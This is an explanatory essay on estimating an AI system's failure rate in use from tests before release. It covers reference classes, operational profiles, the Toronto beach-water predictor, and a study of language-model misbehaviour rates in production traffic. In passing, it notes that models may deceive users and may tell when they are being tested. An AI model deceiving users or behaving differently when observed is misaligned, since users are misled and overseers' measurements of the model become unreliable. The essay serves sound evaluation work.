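# Predicting How Often an AI System Will Fail in Use from Tests Before Release

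## What a predicted failure rate is and why it needs a reference class

A predicted failure rate is an estimate, made before an AI system is released, of how often it will fail in use. The usual way to get one is to run the system on test cases, count the failures, and assume that the same share of later cases will fail. That assumption is safe only when the test cases resemble the later ones in whatever affects failure. Philosophers and statisticians use the term "reference class" for the set of cases in which someone measures a rate before applying it to new cases. A correct failure rate can still mislead people who act on it if it is reported without its reference class.

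### The Toronto beach predictor

Toronto tests its beach water every summer day for E. coli, a bacterium common in sewage. Lab results can take 24 hours, so for years the city used the previous day's sample to decide whether a beach was safe. In June 2022, it switched to a machine-learning model for its two most contaminated beaches, Sunnyside and Marie Curtis. The model forecasts water quality from data such as rainfall, temperature and wind. Its developer, the Montreal start-up Cann Forecast, advertised advisories that were "90% accurate on average".

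According to The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022), the water at Sunnyside exceeded the city's E. coli limit on 50 days that summer and was within it on 44. The model flagged 19 of the 50 unsafe days, and the beach was open on the other 31. The old method, despite its delay, would have missed 23 unsafe days. Toronto's health department confirmed the Sunnyside figures and said its staff made the final decisions, but the flags posted at the two beaches never differed from the model's forecast.

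The advertised 90% is the model's accuracy, the share of all days, safe and unsafe, that it forecast correctly. The 19 out of 50, or 38%, is what statisticians call its sensitivity, the share of unsafe days that it forecast correctly. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and the gap depends on how common unsafe days are. Suppose a model misses 62% of unsafe days, as Toronto's did at Sunnyside, but never raises a false alarm. At a beach where the water is unsafe on 16 days in 100, it will be wrong on about 10 days in 100, which makes it 90% accurate. At Sunnyside the water was unsafe on 50 of 94 days, so even if the model had got all 44 safe days right, it would have been correct on only 63 days, or 67%. The advertised figure was therefore not true of Sunnyside in the summer of 2022, though it may have been true of some collection of beaches and seasons.

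The problem seen in Toronto also occurs elsewhere. In *Wave-driven resuspension as the dominant environmental predictor of enterococci at Chicago beaches*, Ferron, Shrestha and Silva (2026) fitted a separate model to each of 18 Chicago beaches and tested it on the most recent fifth of the data. Their limit for "unsafe" was stricter than the one Chicago uses to issue warnings. At Foster Beach, the model was right on 88% of the test days but caught none of the unsafe ones. It never raised an alarm, so its accuracy was just the share of days when the water was clean. At Oak Street Beach, the model caught every unsafe day but was right only 48% of the time, because it also raised an alarm on more than half of the clean days. A swimmer who wants to avoid getting ill would prefer the Oak Street model, even though it was less accurate.

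A third count came out while the Toronto pilot was still running. Isabel Fleisher of the water-monitoring group Swim Drink Fish told the Toronto Star (*Safe for swimming?*, 2022) that she had found 30 wrong forecasts across the two beaches since early June, which made the model right about half the time. The health department replied that the model was "a significant improvement" on laboratory testing. Checking that claim requires scoring both methods on the same days, and of Sunnyside's 50 unsafe days, the laboratory method got 27 right and the model got 19. The city went back to laboratory testing in 2023 while it worked on a revised model, according to the City of Toronto's *About beach water quality*.

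*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an essay that retells the Toronto story, describes such disappointments as the default when an organisation deploys a risk predictor. That may be right, but the essay supports it with four tools picked because they had failed. These cases show that the pattern recurs. We can't use them to estimate how common it is, because nobody counted the tools that worked.

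### The vocabulary of a failure rate

A failure is any outcome that the people measuring have defined in advance as one. In Toronto, it was a beach posted as safe when the water was over the limit. The failure rate is the share of uses that result in a failure. A slice is a group of cases that share a feature, such as all days at Sunnyside or all days after heavy rain. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a case counts as a failure. Toronto had a good grader, because a laboratory sample showed a day later whether the water had been over the limit.

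Most of the systems that concern AI developers today are large language models, the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these systems, a use is a conversation or a single reply within it (a turn), and production traffic is the real conversations that a released system handles. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in production traffic and expressed the rates per 100,000 turns. No laboratory test can show whether a reply deceived the user, so the researchers gave another language model written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and had it label the replies. The reported rates are the output of this procedure, which the researchers validated but say may be imperfect.

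### One case, many classes

*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) traces the reference class problem to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who took it up in 1949. Both treated a probability as a frequency, the share of a class that has some property. A single person or event has no frequency of its own, so its probability has to come from a class it belongs to. The problem is which class to use, because every individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the frequency can differ from one class to the next.

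Buchholz illustrates the reference class problem with William Smith, a character borrowed from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wants to predict whether he will be alive in 15 years. Smith belongs to two groups, 40-year-old American men and heavy smokers. The survival statistics for both groups are accurate, but they differ considerably.

Courts have faced the same problem. In December 1991, officers at New York's Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin, and evidence at his trial showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount from all eight trips, but the amounts from the first seven were unknown. One estimate multiplied the known amount by eight, treating Shonubi as a class of one, and the judgment that relied on it was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 Nigerian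 smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last known trips. Critics asked why the class should not be all smugglers at Kennedy, or Nigerian smugglers at every airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the class would have given a very different estimate.

A request to a language model also belongs to several reference classes at once. When a nurse asks about a drug dose in Portuguese at the end of a long conversation, the request is a medical question, a Portuguese question, a professional's question and a question asked late in a conversation. If the model fails at a different rate on each of these classes, the request has four defensible predicted failure rates. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that still yields reliable statistics, but that advice is disputed.

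### The rate over all use and the chance on one request

People who ask how often an AI system fails may want to know how many failures to expect over all of its use, or how likely it is to fail on the current request. They often get a single percentage as the answer to both questions, but it answers the first much better than the second.

Suppose that an assistant fails on 1 in 1,000 requests in English and 1 in 100 in Portuguese, and that 90% of its traffic is English and the rest Portuguese. The overall failure rate is each slice's rate multiplied by its share of the traffic, added up:

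0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or 19 failures per 10,000 requests.

A developer who draws a random sample of that traffic will get close to 19 per 10,000 without knowing that language matters, because the sample will contain the two languages in roughly the right proportions. The same is true of every other feature that affects failure, including those nobody has thought of. This makes the overall rate easier to estimate. The class is given in the question (all use), so the developer does not have to find out which features matter. Similarly, a life insurance company can set its premiums from the death rate among its customers without knowing which of them will die.

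A random sample lets the developer predict the overall failure rate without choosing how to classify requests, but predicting the chance of failure on a single request requires that choice. The figure of 19 per 10,000 is wrong for the English speaker by a factor of about two and for the Portuguese speaker by a factor of about five, in opposite directions. Splitting the traffic by language helps, but Portuguese requests also differ by topic or length, and the developer can't work out from the arithmetic when to stop splitting. Adopting a different theory of probability may not solve this problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the common interpretations face it, including those that do not define probability as a frequency.

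William Smith can live his next 15 years only once, but a developer can give a language model the same request a thousand times and count the failures. This gives a useful estimate of the chance of failure for that exact request under those exact settings, but most of what users type after release will be text that no one has tested.

Some philosophers are more hopeful about individual predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from estimating many at once with statistical or machine-learning tools, and argue that scale helps mitigate the problem. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome it in some settings with very rich data, but concedes that it remains serious in many others. Even if they are right, predicting well for each of many individuals requires more than getting the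 total right.

The overall failure rate is easier to get, though not necessarily easy. It depends on the mix of requests as well as on the system. If Portuguese grows from 10% to 30% of the traffic in the example, the overall rate rises from 19 to 37 per 10,000 even though the assistant has not changed.

### Four gaps between a test result and a rate in use

Even if a developer wants only the overall failure rate and has decided whose use it covers, the rate in the tests can differ from the rate in use, because the tests may be unrepresentative, run under the wrong conditions, too few, or wrongly graded.

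Developers often use unrepresentative tests on purpose. OpenAI reports results on what it calls Challenging Prompts, real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them describes only hard cases. Williams and colleagues checked whether this rate at least moved in the same direction as the rate in use from one model to the next. Among misbehaviours whose frequency in use had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did so in 7 of 13 comparisons, about what chance would give. Deployment simulation, in which the new model answers ordinary conversations sampled from an earlier model's traffic, got the direction right in 12 of the 13. The difference is large, though 13 comparisons is a small sample.

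Representative test inputs do not help much if conditions in use differ from those in testing. In mid-August 2022, Toronto's officials discovered that the model had been using faulty weather data for Sunnyside, so an accuracy figure measured with sound data could not have applied there. For language models, the conditions include the tools available to the model and whether it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues predicted that one form of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The rate in use was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction, and the researchers attributed the error mainly to differences between their test environment and the real one.

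The number of tests matters most when failures are rare. The same researchers set roughly 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, as the rate at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT's traffic. At that rate, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts would have only about a 3% chance of containing a failure, so finding none would be very weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

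A test can be graded wrongly even when everything else about it is right. Epic, an American health-records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which usually meant that a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis. According to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, Epic still counted those cases as successful predictions when it evaluated the tool. In the hospitals, 88% of the tool's alerts were false alarms.

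More testing closes only one of these gaps. Testing ten times as many unrepresentative prompts, or marking ten times as many answers with a faulty grader, will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The errors can also partly cancel, as Williams and colleagues point out about their own forecasts, so a prediction may come close to the rate in use partly by luck.

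## Stating whose use, which failures and what conditions the rate covers

Before running any tests, a developer has to decide which failure rate it wants to predict. The standard definition in software engineering, which appears in *Software Reliability Theory*, is that reliability is the probability that software runs without failure "for a specified period of time in a specified environment". Until the developer specifies the period and the environment, nobody can check its prediction against what happens later.

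### What to settle before testing

Suppose a company wants to release a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions, and announces that the assistant fails 1% of the time. To interpret this figure, a customer would need to know who the users are, what service they get, what counts as a failure, what the 1% is a percentage of, and how long the figure will hold.

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) treats the service as the model plus the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), the documents the model can look up, the filters on its answers and the rules for routing requests. A change to any of these can change the failure rate, so the figure applies only to the version that the company tested. A company that rents its model from another developer may not control changes to the model. Zhao cites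 Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

The definition of failure can affect the failure rate as much as the model does. If an assistant answers 80 of 100 legal questions correctly, declines to answer 15 and gets 5 wrong, its failure rate is 5% for someone who thinks it should decline when unsure, and 20% for someone who needed an answer. Zhou and colleagues, whose study Zhao describes, found that in three families of language models, the versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user counts declining to answer as a failure.

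Failures also differ in severity. An awkward sentence and a leaked account number shouldn't count equally, so the company can set a minimum severity or report a separate rate for each level. Civil aviation has a well-known requirement that specifies both a severity and a unit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, gives it as less than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation. The requirement also excludes software faults, which readers couldn't tell from the number alone.

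### How the unit changes the number

A developer can't convert a failure rate per reply into a rate per conversation without knowing how the failures cluster. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.5% of its replies and every conversation contains ten replies. If replies fail independently, the share of conversations with at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. But failures may cluster, because a model that misreads a customer's first message may go on misreading the rest. In the extreme case, where a conversation that goes wrong does so in all ten replies, only 0.5% of conversations contain a failure.

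An hourly figure also depends on traffic. If 4.9% of conversations fail, an assistant has about 98 failed conversations in an hour when it handles 2,000, and about 5 in an hour when it handles 100. Rates per hour suit systems that run continuously, such as a flight controller, but for a support assistant they mostly reflect how busy it is.

If the rate is per task, the developer also has to say when a task ends. Suppose that out of 100 customers with a billing dispute, 90 get a correct answer, 4 get a wrong one and 6 give up partway through. The failure rate is 4% if giving up doesn't count as a failure, 10% if it does, and 4.3% if the developer leaves out the six unfinished conversations. For agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer, Zhao suggests that the unit may have to be the whole mission. An agent can do damage along the way even if its final answer is correct.

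### The operational profile and the probability of failure on demand

After choosing the unit, the developer has to describe what users will ask for and how often. Software engineers call this description an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) treats the profile as a probability distribution, in which each possible input has some probability of being the next one.

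The profile lets the developer calculate the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one request to the system:

probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all possible requests, so the result is the total probability of the requests on which the system fails. The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses the term more narrowly, for dangerous failures of a safety system, but the same sum applies to any failure the developer has defined.

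This version of the formula suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a request well once and badly the next time. To allow for this, the developer replaces f(x) with q(x), the per-prompt failure probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) × q(x)

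A type of request that makes up 1% of the traffic and fails one time in five adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, the same as a type that makes up 0.2% of the traffic and always fails.

Frankl and colleagues concede that a profile of individual inputs is far too detailed to obtain for many applications, and that even a crude approximation takes considerable effort. In practice, developers group requests and estimate each group's share of all requests and its failure rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping requests of similar difficulty, using features such as the type of task and how much evidence the system has.

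Suppose the support assistant gets three kinds of request, and fails on 0.1% of routine requests, 1% of billing disputes and 10% of legal questions. A home customer mostly makes routine requests, while a small-business owner often asks about bills and contracts.

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Home customer's share | Adds to failure rate | Business owner's share | Adds to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
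| Routine | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Billing dispute | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Legal question | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All requests | | 100% | 0.28% | 100% | 2.35% |

The business owner encounters failures more than eight times as often as the home customer, although both use the same assistant. If requests fail independently, the probability of getting through N of them without a failure is (1 − probability of failure on demand)^N. Over 100 requests, the home customer has about a 76% chance of seeing no failures, and the business owner about 9%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as the chance of no failures over a set number of future tasks.

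A small error in the profile can cause a large error in the predicted failure rate when one kind of request fails much more often than the rest. If legal questions are really 2% of the home customer's requests rather than 1%, and routine ones are 89%, the failure rate is 0.38% instead of 0.28%. The developer would have underestimated it by about a quarter, even though it knew the assistant's exact failure rate for each of the three kinds of request.

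### Reliability as a property of the system and its users

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a service together with a specified group of users, not of a language model alone. Two people who run the same program can have different chances of meeting a failure, because one more often makes the requests that trigger it. Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* had already called for "user-centred measures of dependability" before language models were common.

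Users also affect the rate in ways other than their mix of requests. They may have different standards, as with the person who would rather have a refusal than a guess, or they may word the same request differently. In an experiment that Zhao cites, Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts to the model LLaMA-2-13B without changing their meaning, and its accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. That is the largest difference they reported, and Zhao points out that it doesn't show how often formatting causes failures in use. Measuring that would require knowing which formats people actually type. Still, the result means the assistant's 10% failure rate on legal questions might not hold for both customers in the table, even if they ask about the same things.

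Zhao's argument doesn't require a separate figure for every user, because the specified users can be all of a company's customers. If 95% of the support assistant's requests come from people like the home customer and 5% from people like the business owner, its overall failure rate is 0.38%. The company can use that figure for planning, but the failure rate for the business owner is about six times as high.

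Zhao presents a research agenda and says that nobody has yet validated the framework as a whole. The central claim is that if some kinds of request fail more often than others, people who make more of the failure-prone requests will meet more failures. This follows from the formula and doesn't depend on validating the framework. Researchers still need to show how large these differences are for real products, and whether developers can measure profiles well enough to predict them.

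### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate rates

The operational profile also determines which tests can be used to estimate a rate. The tester can draw requests from the profile and observe any failures, which Frankl and colleagues call operational testing and Zhao calls acceptance testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults by choosing requests that seem likely to cause a failure.

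Suppose a fault makes the support assistant fail on 1 request in 10,000 in ordinary use, and a skilled tester can write prompts that trigger it 1 time in 100. With 100 such prompts, the tester has about a 63% chance of finding the fault, compared with 1% for 100 ordinary requests. A company that wants to fix its assistant should therefore use the skilled tester's prompts. But the failure rate on those prompts is a hundred times the rate in use, and the company can't tell this from the test results. It can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if it knows how much more often each kind of request appears in the tests than in use.

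Fixing many faults can leave a system only slightly more reliable, because some faults very rarely cause failures. E. N. Adams examined this at IBM in a 1984 study of nine large software products. According to Zhao, about a third of the faults Adams observed were of a kind that surfaced, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults come to light only because many customers run the same software. Across 1,000 machines running all the time, a fault of this kind would surface about once in five years.

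Zhao calculates from these numbers that removing 100 faults that each surface once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A program with hundreds of known faults can therefore be more reliable than a program with one.

Adams's data are old, but few later researchers have had anything comparable. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most data on software faults don't include how much people used the software. Adams had this information because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

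*Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that went on to show almost no faults in operation. Testers may have examined those modules more thoroughly than the others, so that developers could fix what was wrong. Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort, so they couldn't check this explanation. They don't claim that the result holds for all software, but in this system, anyone using the number of faults found before release to predict faults in operation would have picked the wrong modules.

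Fault counts are even harder to interpret for language models, because a failure usually can't be traced to a particular line of code. Frankl and colleagues argue that "fault" is vague even for ordinary programs, since two programmers may fix the same failure in different ways. They prefer to talk about the set of inputs that a change repairs. Their models also assume that a repair causes no new failures, but retraining a language model may cause new ones. Finding and fixing 500 bad replies is probably useful, but the developer still has to test on ordinary requests to learn how much the failure rate has fallen.

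### Users who react to the model

All of this assumes that the developer can find a realistic operational profile. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, doubt that this is possible for open-ended conversation. They argue that although anyone can write down a probability distribution over possible conversations, future conversations may not follow it. What a user types depends partly on what the model has just said, and records of past conversations can't by themselves establish how users will respond in future. They conclude that an average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can't serve as a guarantee without some further reason to expect later conversations to resemble the test ones.

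This is a serious problem for the formula, in which p(x) describes the users and q(x) describes the system. If users react to the system, a change to q(x) can also change p(x). Suppose the company improves its support assistant so that it fails on 8% of legal questions instead of 10%, and its performance on other questions stays the same. Home customers notice that its legal answers are clearer and start asking more legal questions, so their mix shifts from 90/9/1 to 85/9/6. Their failure rate rises from 0.28% to 0.655%, even though the assistant is no worse on any kind of request. A developer who tested the new version on the old mix would have predicted a fall to 0.26%.

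Testing a model alone can miss what happens when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group who used whatever resources they normally would. Some users left out important information, some didn't follow good recommendations, and the models sometimes misinterpreted what users told them.

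But the researchers did measure how well people and models performed together. Their experiment is good evidence against testing with ready-made questions alone. It doesn't rule out estimating a failure rate for a defined group of people doing a defined task.

Choosing a larger unit also removes part of the difficulty. Frankl and colleagues suggest treating a whole sequence of inputs to an interactive program, starting from a standard reset state, as a single input. For a support assistant, the developer can treat the problem that brings the customer to the assistant as the request, and everything that follows, including the customer's reactions, as part of the outcome. In the formula, p(x) becomes the share of customers who arrive with problem x, and q(x) becomes the chance that the resulting conversation ends in failure. This helps because the assistant's replies can't change why that customer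 came. However, the developer can't measure q(x) with a fixed script and needs real people or a simulation that reacts as they would. Over several months, customers may also start to bring different problems as they learn what the assistant is good at.

### A bounded and versioned claim

The other reply is to make a narrower claim. Mukundan and colleagues themselves accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution of inputs. They want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers.

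Zhao gives an example of such a claim for an invented customer-support service. The service can read a limited summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, but it can't change the account. The unit is one conversation about a billing dispute. The conversation ends when the customer gets an answer, is passed to a human, gives up or reaches a set limit. A serious failure is one at severity level 3 or above, such as materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the problem has been solved. The company may accept a particular version of the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. (If the company repeated the whole test many times, a bound calculated this way would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.) The claim expires after a stated period, or earlier if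 the service or its use changes too much.

In Zhao's illustration, tests give an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should not accept the service, because the tests don't rule out a rate above 2.5%. The true rate may still be lower than that, and further testing might bring the bound down. The bound's reliability depends on the assumptions behind it, including how the company has allowed for related tests and grading errors.

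For a service this narrow, a bounded claim answers much of the objection. Customers come with a limited range of problems, and the company has records of earlier disputes and can watch for changes in what people ask. But the claim is about the new assistant, and before release the records can only show how customers behaved with an earlier assistant or with human staff. The company has to assume that customers will behave similarly with the new one.

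OpenAI's experience suggests that this assumption is sometimes good enough. Williams and colleagues simulated deployments by reusing conversations with earlier models, and they nearly always predicted the direction of change correctly. That would have been unlikely if users' reactions to each new model had completely changed the mix of requests. But the direction is easier to predict than the rate, and their method tests only the new model's next reply, so it can't show how the conversation would have continued.

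The reply is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may ask about anything and talk for hours. Its developer can make bounded claims about particular uses, such as answering billing questions in English, but these don't give a failure rate for other uses. The reply is weakest when people are trying to make the system fail. As Zhao acknowledges, attackers can change their requests in response to the system's defences, so a rate measured on ordinary use is of little use for predicting how often they will succeed. Where a developer can't justify any distribution of requests, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims about them. The developer might then be able to say that its assistant handled 50 described situations correctly, without claiming a failure rate for situations it didn't test.

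## How narrow the reference class can and should be

A bounded claim specifies which uses a failure rate covers, but not how finely to divide them. A developer whose claim covers questions in every language could report one rate for all requests, one for each language, or one for each language and topic. Each added feature makes the requests in a class more alike, which helps prediction, but leaves fewer of them from which to estimate the rate. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding how narrow a class should be, mostly with a single person or event in mind.

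### Reichenbach's rule

Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest reference class for which suitable statistics can be compiled". Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, apply this advice to a patient called Eric, who has jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, a doctor who knows nothing else about Eric should give him an 80% probability of hepatitis. Suppose the doctor then learns that Eric has recently travelled. If there are suitable statistics for jaundiced patients who have recently travelled, the doctor should use their rate instead of the 80%. If the statistics give only a range for the class, Eric's probability has the same range.

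It is hard to decide what counts as "suitable". Suppose a developer grades an assistant's answers to 10,000 requests drawn at random from its traffic, then looks at two narrower subsets of the sample.

| Class | Tests | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.37% to 0.66% |
| Danish requests | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.24% to 7.0% |
| Danish requests about drug doses | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |

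The last column gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with each result. The developer learns almost nothing from the five tests in the bottom row, since an assistant that failed on one such request in five would still pass all five about a third of the time. Yet Bacchus and colleagues, in a first attempt at a definition, count any range narrower than 0 to 100% as suitable. The bottom row meets that standard, even though it would only predict a failure rate between 0 and 52% for a Dane asking about a drug dose. They add that a good definition is hard to find.

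Hájek, who discusses the rule with "reliable" in place of "suitable", calls the condition vague and doubts that a minimum sample size could make it precise. Buchholz partly disagrees. He argues that when the aim is prediction, statistics are reliable to the extent that they lead to accurate predictions, and that this depends in large part on sample size.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg made the condition precise with a rule that Loui (2013) turned into a computer program in *Computing Reference Classes*. A narrower class takes precedence over a broader one unless its interval contains the broader one's interval. In that case, the rule treats the containing interval as a vaguer version of the same answer and uses the more precise one. Both Danish slices fail this test against the full sample, so the developer should predict 0.5% for Danish requests despite the observed 2%. If 20 of 1,000 Danish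 tests had failed, the Danish interval would have been about 1.2% to 3.1%. That doesn't overlap with the overall interval, so the developer should then have used the Danish rate.

This rule is usable, but the vagueness that Hájek complained of remains in the choice of confidence level, which the developer has to make. With 80% intervals instead of 95% ones, the range for Danish requests is about 0.53% to 5.2% and the range for all requests is 0.41% to 0.60%. Neither range contains the other any more, so the rule uses the narrower class and the prediction rises from 0.5% to 2%.

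### Maximal specificity and homogeneous classes

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, proposed his requirement of maximal specificity in the 1960s for a different purpose, explaining past events. He required that nothing already known about a case should place it in a smaller class with a different rate. Suppose a patient recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin, and a doctor explains this by the high recovery rate among patients who take it. The explanation fails if the doctor knows that the patient's strain was resistant to penicillin, because the recovery rate for resistant infections is much lower.

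Under Hempel's requirement, a developer who knows that the assistant fails more often on Danish requests must not quote the overall rate to a Danish customer. But the requirement is relative to what people know. A developer who has never compared languages can quote the overall rate and satisfy it. If a comparison then shows a difference, continuing to quote that rate to Danish customers would violate it.

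Wesley Salmon replaced the search for the narrowest class with a search for the broadest one that is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant feature would split it into parts with different rates. Buchholz gives Salmon's definition of relevance. Within a class A, a feature C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A)

A feature C is relevant if knowing that a case has it changes the probability of the outcome. The developer starts with all requests and splits them by every feature known to be relevant, and no others. If failures are equally common on every day of the week, splitting 10,000 tests by weekday would leave about 1,430 per class without improving the prediction. Under a literal reading of Reichenbach's rule, the developer would still make the split, because "asked on a Tuesday" is a narrower class and 1,430 tests are enough for a fairly reliable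 rate.

Salmon's definition is easy to misapply when features interact. Suppose half of the requests to an assistant are in English and half in Danish, and half of the requests in each language have an attached file. The assistant fails on 3% of English requests with a file and 1% without, and on 1% of Danish requests with a file and 3% without. It therefore fails on 2% of requests in each language, and on 2% of requests both with and without a file. A developer who checks one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters and treat the class as homogeneous, even though some requests are three times as likely to fail as others.

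Checking every combination of features soon becomes impossible. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million classes, so 10,000 tests would leave at least 99% of them empty. The features that matter may also be missing from the list. Buchholz reports that Salmon distinguished epistemic homogeneity, in which a class has been split by every feature known to be relevant, from objective homogeneity, in which no relevant feature remains, known or unknown. A developer can aim for epistemic homogeneity but can't confirm objective homogeneity, since a class may look uniform only because there are too few tests to reveal a difference or because nobody has recorded the feature that causes it.

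### What a narrower class gains and costs

When the rates are known, there is a good argument for using the narrowest possible reference class. Buchholz credits Thorn (2017) and Wallmann (2017) with showing formally that the narrowest class gives the predictions closest to the actual values.

A simple case shows why. Suppose half of an assistant's requests fail 2% of the time and the other half 10%, so the overall rate is 6%. A forecaster can be scored by taking the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), squaring it, and averaging over all requests. Forecasting 6% for everything gives an average squared error of 0.0564. Forecasting 2% and 10% for the two halves gives 0.0548. In general, splitting a class reduces the squared error by

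Σ wₛ × (rₛ − r)²

where wₛ is the share of requests in slice s, rₛ is its failure rate and r is the overall rate. A square can't be negative, so splitting never makes the forecasts worse on average, and it makes them better whenever the slices differ.

But this assumes that the developer knows each slice's rate exactly. A rate estimated from n tests has an expected squared error of rₛ(1 − rₛ)/n, which grows as the slice shrinks. The slice's own rate is the better forecast only when this is smaller than (rₛ − r)², the squared error from using the overall rate instead. (The overall rate has a sampling error too, but with 10,000 tests it is small enough to ignore here.)

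If the true failure rate for Danish requests is 2% and the overall rate is 0.5%, the break-even point is about 88 tests. With the 100 tests in the table, the Danish figure would typically be off by 1.4 percentage points and the overall figure by 1.5. If the true Danish rate were 1%, the break-even point would be about 400 tests. The closer a slice's rate is to the overall rate, the more tests the developer needs before it is worth estimating separately.

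The developer can't apply this formula directly, because it contains the true rate of the slice, which is what the tests are supposed to find. The developer can also blend the two rates, an approach called pooling, rather than choose between them. Still, the calculation shows that the formal argument for narrow classes and the practical warning against them can both be right, because the argument is about classes whose rates are known and the warning is about rates that someone has to estimate.

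### Classes that overlap, and classes made to order

All the classes in the table are nested, so it is clear which of any two is narrower. Hájek points out that most classes can't be ranked this way. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither contains the other. Counting features doesn't show which is narrower, because one added feature may cut a class in half and another may remove almost nobody.

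Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a story about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. The attendees included 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if he is classed with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if with the Scouts, and 33% if with the Canadians.

The story is meant to have no answer, but with these numbers it does. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. With 20 payers, the story would have no answer, as intended. Similarly, a developer with counts for two overlapping slices can sometimes use the totals to narrow down the rate where they overlap. Loui's program was designed to use such constraints, but he found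 that the search was slow because relevant facts could be anywhere in the program's stored information.

Test counts often don't determine what failure rate to expect. Suppose an assistant fails on 0.5% of all requests, 2% of Danish ones and 3% of those about drug doses, and the developer has no tests of Danish requests about drug doses. On the usual reading of Reichenbach, the developer can't infer anything about the failure rate on such requests. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues against this reading and says that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible.

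One such method, which Loui recommends for conflicts of this kind, is to imagine pairs made up of one Danish request and one drug-dose request, keep only the pairs in which both fail or both succeed, and find the share in which both fail. For rates x and y, this is

xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy)

With rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 0.06%. So a request in two unusually risky classes would be safer than the average request, which is hard to believe. The formula treats any rate below 50% as evidence against failure, when it should compare each rate with the overall rate of 0.5%. If the developer starts from the overall rate and assumes that each feature independently raises the odds of failure, the same statistics give about 11%, nearly 180 times as high. That is more plausible, but only tests of Danish drug-dose requests could check the assumption of independence.

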